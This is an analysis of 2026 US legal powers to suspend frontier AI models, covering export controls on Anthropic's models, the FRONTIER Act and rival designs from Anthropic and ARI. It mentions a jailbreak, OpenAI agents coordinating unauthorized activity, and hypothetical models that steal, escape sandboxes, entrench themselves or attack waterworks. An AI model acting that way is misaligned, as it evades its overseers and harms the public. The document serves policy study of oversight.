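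Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a partial answer in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban, unless CAISI reached that view only after the order.

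### Old statutes as reserve powers

Legislators usually create a reserved power on purpose, but officials can also find one in an old statute. They look for a broadly worded power, argue that it covers the new event, and act without waiting for Congress. When Congress passed the 2018 Act, it expected technologies that it could not name, so it included a provision on emerging ones. But it was legislating about exports, and an official who uses that provision for something else gets a remedy designed for exports.

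The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) surveyed such statutes in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from about 2024, and concluded that existing law could support parts of a licensing system but not a full one. Export controls were among the most promising candidates because the government could act immediately by letter, as it did in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China and Russia. However, the regulations generally exempt software that its owner has published without restrictions. Courts in the 1990s also struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as violations of free speech. The method used in June therefore works best on models that a company keeps on its own servers and poorly on models whose weights anyone can download.

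The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must concern a threat that comes in substantial part from abroad. LawAI suggested that the government might use the Act to require safety evaluations before a developer sells subscriptions overseas. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a model's weights or answers count. The Supreme Court has narrowed the Act since the memorandum, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that the power to regulate imports does not include imposing tariffs.

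The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, does not require a foreign link, so it could apply to training and internal use inside the United States. It lets the president put government contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory, officials could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or order a developer to do other work before it trains a dangerous model. LawAI thought this unlikely because no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War. President Biden used another part of the Act in 2023 to make developers report safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act also lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, and at the time of the memorandum its term ran to September 2025. The Pentagon nonetheless threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in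 February 2026, to obtain Claude rather than stop it.

LawAI's most remote example is a 1934 communications law that lets the president, in a war or national emergency, close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. Congress had radio transmitters in mind, but the wording might cover most of the computers in a data centre. No president has used this power, and LawAI doubted that courts would allow it to be used this way.

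### Clear authorization and the end of deference

The Supreme Court has recently become more suspicious of this method. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorized it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency move the country's electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. One reason was that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact such programmes.

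A challenger could make a similar argument about the June order, which withdrew a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, while a bill on remote access was still before Congress. The government could answer that it restricted only two models from one company for less than three weeks, and that the doctrine does not apply to national security, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh has suggested. In the tariff case, three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the president had invoked an emergency and foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation, so the Court has not settled how the doctrine applies to national security.

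*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves which reading of an ambiguous statute is best, although Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. For the previous forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. Under that approach, the Commerce Department might have won by showing that it was reasonable to read "export" as including access to a model. Now it would have to persuade a judge that this is the best reading, and its own earlier opinions would count against it.

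These two doctrines may help a developer less than they seem to. The 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which is the usual basis for suing an agency and the statute the Court interpreted in *Loper Bright*. A challenger might therefore have to meet a much harder test, showing that the department plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A short order can also end before a judge rules on it, as Legion found.

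The uncertainty is therefore greatest for long-lasting measures. An official can probably use a vague old power for a few weeks, because the developer will want to negotiate. A permanent licensing system based on the same power would give courts time to strike it down. In a real emergency, a developer that thinks an order is unlawful might go to court or refuse to comply just when delay would do the most harm.

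### The voluntary review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.

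Under section 3(c), nothing in the part of the order on model releases authorizes a mandatory licence or approval for new models. This only prevents officials from citing that part of the order as their authority. Another section preserves all of agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could require an export licence without contradicting the order. Companies cannot enforce any part of the order in court.

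OpenAI was the next company to face restrictions. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company in late June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first such request the US government had made before a release. OpenAI began with around 20 partners, and the government had to approve each one. The company objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It made the model generally available on 9 July, about two weeks later.

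Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents. Officials described it privately to a handful of companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worry other developers may stay out because they do not know what they would be joining. The framework was still secret on 10 September.

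Critics including the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute call this a licensing system in all but name. Two people told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need the government's approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

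OpenAI confirmed that officials held back GPT-5.6, so the evidence for that is strong, but nobody has published the criteria they used. The claim about later models rests mainly on anonymous sources. Still, Kessler's testimony makes it hard to accept the description of the review as "voluntary." Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they avoid the review. A company that has seen Anthropic lose its best product for more than two weeks does not need a formal order to cooperate.

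One argument for secrecy is that publishing a test of hacking ability could reveal what American intelligence agencies can do, or help developers train their models to score below the threshold. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there may be little worth publishing. These are reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't explain why the government cannot publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a developer can contest it.

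### Speed, and who can correct a mistake

The government moved from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. It needed only a finding of unacceptable risk, not a definition that mentioned jailbreaks. California's law, by comparison, would have required Anthropic to report the jailbreak only if it had led to serious harm. This speed would have been very valuable if Fable had given attackers a new weapon. Officials also asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before they issued the order.

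The available evidence suggests that the danger was much smaller, since weaker models could do the same things. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The order also took Mythos away from organizations using it to repair their software, so it may have weakened the defences it was meant to protect.

False alarms under a law are tolerable if somebody corrects them quickly, but in this case nobody outside the administration had both the power and the time to do so. The letter had no expiry date and would remain in force until the department revised or withdrew it, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating with the officials who had restricted them.

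The lack of published criteria also makes abuse hard to detect. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. That might be favouritism, or officials might have had evidence that Fable was different. If there were a published standard, outsiders could check by comparing the models against it.

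The order may also distort future warnings. The government learned of the jailbreak from a company that had invested in Anthropic and presumably did not want Anthropic's best models to become unavailable. Other partners may now hesitate to pass on what their researchers find, while a competitor may report its findings too readily.

Days before the order, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill that would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

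## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that threatens a catastrophe. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Officials had to stretch export law to stop Anthropic's models in June, but the bill would create a dedicated power, with a deadline for almost every step. The trigger is less satisfactory because the Secretary could act only on certain kinds of mass harm, so the bill would cover some dangers that nobody has predicted but miss others.

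### The trigger

The bill defines a catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as the California, New York and Illinois laws. It keeps the "foreseeable and material" test and the thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The conduct it lists is also largely the same, and includes helping with weapons, committing cyberattacks or crimes such as theft without meaningful human oversight, and evading control. The bill adds cyber weapons to that list, and help with a weapon counts only if the help is not publicly available.

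Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The definition also leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so the Secretary could not base an order on the Pentagon's lawful use of a model.

An emergency order requires the risk to be "imminent", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must therefore be present or impending, but the harm itself may be much further off. Suppose a model can already help to design a virus, and the Secretary expects someone to bypass its safeguards within two years. The risk exists today, so it is arguably "present". On this reading, "imminent" excludes almost nothing. However, a judge might well prefer the ordinary meaning of the word, since the power appears in Section 8, which is headed "Emergency orders". A Secretary who acted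 early could not be sure of winning in court.

The bill sets no minimum probability and does not require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits. The official in the hypothetical example at the start stopped work too early even though he counted a fifth of the benefit. An official who counts none of it could stop a model at any probability that a court would accept as "material".

### From a provisional order to a final one

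Every stop begins with a provisional order, which requires a preliminary determination but no technical assessment. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary may skip these steps but must explain why in writing. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so a few hours might be enough.

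The order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it. It can cover all development, release or internal use of a model, or only certain users, purposes or means of access, and it can be conditional on safeguards. For example, the Secretary could bar a model from hacking tasks until the developer installs a better filter. The order must identify the circumstances that create the risk, set criteria for lifting the order and describe any fix that would work. The Secretary can act without knowing of a fix, which matters when nobody understands the danger, but sensible criteria for lifting the order would then be hard to write.

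Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to apply for a hearing. If it applies on 3 March, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 2 April. The provisional order then lapses by 9 April, seven days after the last date for the decision, unless the Secretary has issued a final order. If the developer never applies, the provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same activity without materially different facts.

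At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof. The developer receives all the information the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified material, so officials might hesitate to base an order on secret intelligence. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Such a hearing can correct a factual mistake, but it is unlikely to restrain a Secretary who acts in bad faith.

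A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must first apply them in a technical assessment. A Secretary who wants more discretion therefore has a reason not to publish any. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would administer most of the Act, but the Secretary appoints that official and may overrule them.

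A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets the stated criteria or the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Congress receives every order within three days. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

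### When a judge can step in

No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the provisional order lapses or the Secretary withdraws it first, no court ever decides whether it was lawful. A stop as short as the 18-day one in June could therefore end without any review outside the department.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. The exception may not cover a developer's claim that the Secretary used the power to punish it for public criticism, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic, because that claim would challenge one order rather than the statute. A judge might still hear the case, since judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims altogether.

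A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, which the judge may do only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges review whether an official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, even if they would have made a different decision themselves. In the example, the developer might have no final order to challenge until early April, a month after its model stopped.

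The department that mistakenly ordered a stop therefore has the first chance to correct it, and there is no independent check until weeks later.

### Penalties and related models

A developer that breaks an order can be fined $10 million per violation per day. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, this is less than a fifth of one day's sales, so a single daily fine might not deter it. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to do so, could also go to prison for up to ten years, which executives would probably take more seriously.

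A developer might try to escape an order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The bill therefore extends each order to modified versions, including those the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. An order also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, so an order against one model could delay its successors even if nobody had found them dangerous. The Secretary can exempt such models, either in the order or later.

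An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. It does not bind a rival that has independently trained a model on the same outputs, so the Secretary would need a separate order against that rival.

### The only federal route

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer look for emergency powers in old laws to deal with such a risk, and could use another statute only if it expressly referred to Section 8. Any action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

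The limit applies when catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of an official's reason for a restriction. Officials could still restrict a model because foreign intelligence services were using it, exclude its developer from military contracts, or enforce privacy and consumer protection laws. These other grounds can overlap with catastrophic risk. If a model helps a foreign army attack power stations, it creates an export problem and perhaps a catastrophic risk, and an official who wanted to avoid Section 8 would mention only the export problem. If the official gave no reasons, as in June, a judge would have to reconstruct them from emails and testimony.

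The clause would also give some officials a reason to understate the danger. An official who believes that a model could soon kill thousands of people must follow Section 8, with its hearing, time limits and reports to Congress, while one who alleges a smaller danger can use an older law that may give the developer less protection.

### How officials would learn of a danger

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The four kinds of incident are unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

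The House bill's four kinds of reportable incident largely follow the state laws. But California requires developers to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or injury. The House bill drops that condition, so developers must report three of the four kinds even if no harm has occurred. The bill keeps the states' 24-hour deadline for warning law enforcement of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

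This might have changed what happened before the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May. If its members knew enough to recognize a loss of control, the company would have had to report it about six weeks before the break-in began. OpenAI could have replied that the team had seen too little to conclude that.

The act would also require "very large" developers to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would have access to the company's records, systems and staff, and would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. It would judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh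 its catastrophic risk.

If a verifier decides that "emergent model capabilities", new information or changes to a model undermine its earlier conclusions, it must file an extra report within seven days. If it finds that inadequate safeguards create an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but need not issue one.

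A verifier depends on developers for business, so it has some reason to avoid alarming reports. The bill also gives it a reason to make such reports. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. But people harmed in a catastrophe can sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, not for ordinary carelessness.

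The bill comes closest to addressing unpredictable models directly with the phrase "emergent model capabilities," which lets a verifier act on an ability that nobody had named in advance. But the verifier must still connect that ability to a catastrophic risk, so the bill leaves more room for unforeseen abilities than for unforeseen harms.

### Three failures the bill did not list

The definitions are easiest to judge against particular events. The three in the table are invented.

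| Failure | Must the developer report it? | Could the Secretary stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A model steals $2 billion in 20,000 small thefts | Probably, as a loss of control | Only if the thefts form a single incident |
| A model gains influence over decisions without committing a crime | Only if someone can show deception of the developer or loss of control | Probably not |
| A model escapes from a test and does no harm | Yes, on the natural reading | Only with evidence that it could cause mass harm |

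In the first case, a model that pays invoices for 20,000 companies diverts $100,000 from each. The total, $2 billion, is twice the bill's threshold, and the bill's list of conduct includes theft without human oversight. The case is difficult because the bill does not define "single incident". If copies of the model had coordinated the thefts, as OpenAI's agents coordinated through their message board, the Secretary could reasonably treat them as one incident. If each copy had separately learned to steal this way, the developer could point to 20,000 incidents, none of them close to $1 billion. The Secretary might answer that one fault in training caused them all, but "incident" usually means an event, not its cause. Other agencies could still act under fraud or consumer protection laws, because the exclusivity clause would not apply.

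The second model advises banks, hospitals and government departments. Its advice is usually good, but it consistently favours choices that make the model harder to replace. After two years, many of these institutions cannot work without it. The model has not helped anyone with a weapon or stolen anything, and people have approved every decision. Its users could switch it off at any time and choose not to, though the Secretary might still argue that it is evading their control. Even if a court accepted that argument, the Secretary would have to show a risk of mass injury or $1 billion of damage in one incident, and the bill does not count a loss of independence as harm. If the model hid its aim from its users but not from its developer, the rule on reporting deception would not apply either.

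The last model breaks out of a sandbox and spends two days on the developer's internal network, but damages nothing before staff shut it down. This looks like a loss of control, and the bill does not exclude accidents during tests. The developer might argue that it never lost control because it could have stopped the model at any moment. Congress could prevent that argument by defining "loss of control." *The AI Kill Switch Act*, another House bill, would not require a report here. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that developers offer to others.

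An escape proves that the model can evade control, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct. To justify an emergency order, the Secretary would then need evidence only about the scale of possible harm. If tests had shown that the same model could disable hospital computers, the case for an order would be strong. If the model could do little outside the sandbox, the right response would be the report rather than a stop.

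### What "foreseeable" requires

The Secretary's emergency power covers only foreseeable risks, but the Secretary can still use it against failures that nobody foresaw when the developer began training. This is because the Secretary judges whether a risk is foreseeable when making the finding, with whatever evidence has appeared by then. Nobody may have expected a model to get into hospital systems, but once a tester has watched it do so, the risk to patients is foreseeable.

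Other parts of the bill support this reading. Verifiers must revise their conclusions when new abilities emerge, and the Secretary must base each renewal on current facts. Neither duty would make much sense if only the risks known at the outset counted.

An emergency order still requires evidence that points to mass harm through one of the listed kinds of conduct. Suppose a new model scores far above its predecessor on every test and its developer cannot explain why. A two-week pause to study the model might be prudent, but not knowing what it will do is not a finding of foreseeable risk. The power can therefore be used against unexpected dangers that give some warning, but not to prevent a disaster that is itself the first evidence of danger.

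The word "foreseeable" also causes a problem in the reporting rules. A developer must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, but the bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it was foreseeable. If a model killed 60 people in a way nobody could have foreseen, the developer would not have to report the deaths under this rule, though it might have to report a loss of control. The Secretary could still stop the model, because a second disaster would then be foreseeable. Congress could close the reporting gap by covering "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, as the EU AI Act does.

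### Between a report and a shutdown

Supporters of the bill consider the high threshold a strength. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be outdated. The bill instead leaves technical judgments to competing verifiers. The department licenses these verifiers and intervenes only when catastrophe is imminent. King thinks this arrangement lets developers keep adapting their own safety methods. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, praising a "targeted approach" that covers only a handful of companies.

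A narrow trigger also makes up for weak review. The Secretary can stop a model for up to 45 days before any judge considers the order, which is easier to accept when the Secretary must allege a risk of mass death or enormous damage than if any serious harm were enough. Developers may also report escapes more readily if reports rarely lead to a stop.

But a high threshold for stopping a model is safest when officials have milder powers they can use before it is met, and the bill provides few. A verifier can recommend improvements, and the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about them, but the bill does not expressly require the developer to carry them out. The Under Secretary can set minimum requirements for safety frameworks by regulation, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce them, but new regulations take months. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes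 independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the more basic objection that developers would still decide whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweigh the risks. Verifiers assess that balance for the largest companies, but they cannot prevent a release. As in the state laws, the developer keeps the residual control right until the Secretary issues an order.

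The Secretary may also lack the facts to justify an emergency order. Only very large developers, probably about five companies, need a verifier. The emergency power covers every frontier developer, but nobody has a duty to refer a smaller company's model to the Secretary. The bill also gives officials no general power to demand documents, question staff or inspect computers. They can order an extra assessment of the largest companies and read the verifier's full reports, but for other developers they depend mainly on what the companies disclose. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand documents and test a model itself.

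Employees could fill part of this gap, because the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. But the bill does not protect employees from dismissal for reporting, and ARI criticizes it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the Act.

The bill might not cover some dangerous models. The Under Secretary can raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but cannot lower it. King warns that better training methods could let a developer reach the same abilities with less computation, so a model as dangerous as today's could fall below the threshold. He would let officials move the threshold in either direction, and would prefer that the bill also cover models that score highly on tests of dangerous ability. He also objects that a company counts as very large only if both its revenue and its spending are high. A research company that had spent $10 billion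 but sold nothing would not need a verifier.

Congress could make the trigger more flexible without letting officials act on minor harm. It could keep the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion but drop the list of conduct and count related incidents together. The Secretary could then act on the small thefts, or on a supervised model whose bad advice threatened to cause an explosion at a chemical plant. This change would give more power to an official whose first decisions no court can review, so it would be easier to defend if judges could hear challenges to provisional orders within days. It would still not cover a model that only gained influence, because that harm cannot be measured in casualties or dollars.

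### The override of state laws

The bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its targets include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Those states could argue that the word "new" spares laws already in force, though the summary suggests that the sponsors meant otherwise. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

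The override would take effect immediately, but the federal system would take time to build. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the largest would not need a verifier until at least a year after the department licensed one that could take on a client. Officials could therefore receive fewer reports in the first months than they do under state law. ARI expects the market for verifiers to take years to develop and objects that the override never expires.

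A state might still be able to create its own emergency power to halt a dangerous model. The exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, and the override of state rules on disclosure, audits and reporting does not clearly cover shutdown orders. A developer would surely argue, though, that the state power conflicted with the federal one.

### After the November elections

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September and to add rules on containing models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a possible full House vote in December, as Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this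 Summer* (2026) reported.

The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This is the intermediate power that Fathom wanted. The bill would also override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is stricter. That may not be obvious if, for example, the state law requires faster reports but of fewer incidents.

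Politico reported that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is not yet clear whether the definition of catastrophic risk or the limits on court review will change.

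The original bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, unless both houses pass it and the President signs it first. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need 60 votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill with her, who had not agreed to the changes. Losing him would make the extra votes harder to find.

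## Two rival designs: a judge first or an official first

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could stop a model at once, and a court might not review the order for weeks. Two other 2026 proposals would involve a judge much sooner. Anthropic showed a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, to a few congressional offices in September, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under that draft, only a federal judge could stop a model. Under a blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August, an official could stop a model immediately but would have to go to court within 72 hours to keep it stopped.

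| | Anthropic's draft | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreseeable, imminent risk above California's harm threshold, from one of three listed causes | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who stops the model | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Secretary's written request | A senior official in an office that the statute names |
| Evidence | A detailed finding that no alternative would prevent the harm | "Substantial evidence" once the case reaches court |
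| Permitted actions | Suspending development, release or internal use | The same, plus ordering safeguards or a recall |
| Expiry | Apparently for the judge to decide | After 72 hours without a court petition, or a fixed period without a ruling |

### Anthropic's draft

In its statement on the June order, quoted in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (Brown, 2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

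The process would usually start with an independent evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model.

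The three listed causes are a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control. This list is shorter than the one in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, which also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that fraud using AI would not count either.

### ARI's blueprint

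ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls its proposed power a "residual emergency authority", which is close to the economists' term for the right to decide whatever the rules leave open. ARI intends it for dangers that the ordinary federal safety standards did not anticipate, when officials could not write new standards in time. The proposal does not set a minimum number of deaths or list the causes that would qualify. It would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

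If the government petitions a court within 72 hours, the order stays in force while the court considers it on a fast schedule. The order lapses if the court does not rule within a fixed period, the length of which ARI does not specify. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" normally means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which can be less than it takes to show that the conclusion is more likely true than not. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the judge would not defer to the Secretary's finding.

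The blueprint has two gaps that Congress would need to fill. It doesn't forbid a second 72-hour order on the same facts when the first lapses, whereas the FRONTIER Act does. ARI also describes the power as one for dangers the standards don't yet cover, so a developer that was ignoring a standard could argue that the standard already covered the danger and that the emergency order was therefore unlawful.

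### Reporting what the rules left out

The reporting rules in the state laws, the EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act depend on lists of incidents or harms. ARI also requires examiners to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the developer's own framework addresses. Their finding can justify an emergency order. If an examiner saw a model begin to interfere with hospital equipment in a way no standard mentioned, that gap would be a reason to report it.

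The examiner would still have to recognize that the harm was severe and imminent. When OpenAI's agents started using a shared service as a message board in May 2026, an examiner might have found this strange without expecting severe harm soon. A developer could also promise in its framework to "monitor for unexpected abilities" and then claim that the framework addressed every possible danger. Congress could prevent this by requiring a specific safeguard against the danger in question.

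The two designs differ in who examines developers. ARI would start with government staff, including a permanent team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could later take over part of the work if enough good ones existed, but the government would always do some examinations in every field itself. Verifiers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would apply to the share of a verifier's revenue that came from one developer. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would rely much more on an evaluator paid by the developer.

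### Stopping before an emergency

ARI expects officials to use the emergency power rarely, because each developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions under which it would stop development or deployment. Developers can already set such conditions voluntarily, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the three leading developers have each abandoned or worked around safety commitments in the past two years. Under the blueprint, the government would set minimum standards for frameworks, so a developer could not simply raise a threshold when a model reached it.

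If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI suggests that the developer halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. This could become a stronger power than the emergency order. That order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court, but the blueprint sets no time limit for a dispute over a safeguard. An official who wanted to avoid a judge might therefore prefer to contest a safeguard. A deadline for resolving disputes would remove that incentive.

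The frameworks would have to cover five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive hacking;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations;
- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control.

Regulators could add categories but could not drop any of these, because they would be written into the statute. Similarly, officials could relax a technical requirement in the minimum standards if safety research made it unnecessary, but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. These limits protect the rules from a regulator that favours the industry. It is less clear whether a regulator could drop a category it had added, since that category would not be in the statute. If it could not, the regulator might hesitate to add a category for a danger it did not yet understand.

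The whole regime would end nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each part beforehand. Nine years is a long time in this field; OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model nine years before ARI published the blueprint. A deadlocked Congress could also let the emergency power expire when officials needed it.

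### An emergency on a Friday

Suppose that at noon on a Friday an examiner sees a model in internal use break into the control systems of several city waterworks. The model could start poisoning the water at noon on Saturday. The developer believes the examiner has misread the records and refuses to shut the model down. The danger meets the triggers in both proposals, so they differ here in when each step happens. In the table, the times marked with an asterisk are based on assumptions, and the others follow from the two proposals.

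| Step | ARI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft, quick evaluator | Anthropic's draft, slow evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner sees the danger | Friday noon | Friday noon | Friday noon |
| Examiner completes an assessment | Not required | Friday 1 p.m.* | Sunday noon* |
| Government receives the report | Friday 1 p.m.* | Friday 1 p.m.* | Wednesday noon |
| Official decides | Friday 5 p.m.* | Saturday 1 a.m.* | Wednesday midnight* |
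| Judge decides | After the stop | Saturday 7 a.m.* | Thursday 6 a.m.* |
| Time from discovery to stop | 5 hours | 19 hours | 138 hours |

The table allows ARI's official four hours to take advice and issue an order. It allows the Commerce Secretary 12 hours, because the Secretary must also show that nothing else would work. It allows the judge six hours, assuming one is available overnight and can act before holding a full hearing.

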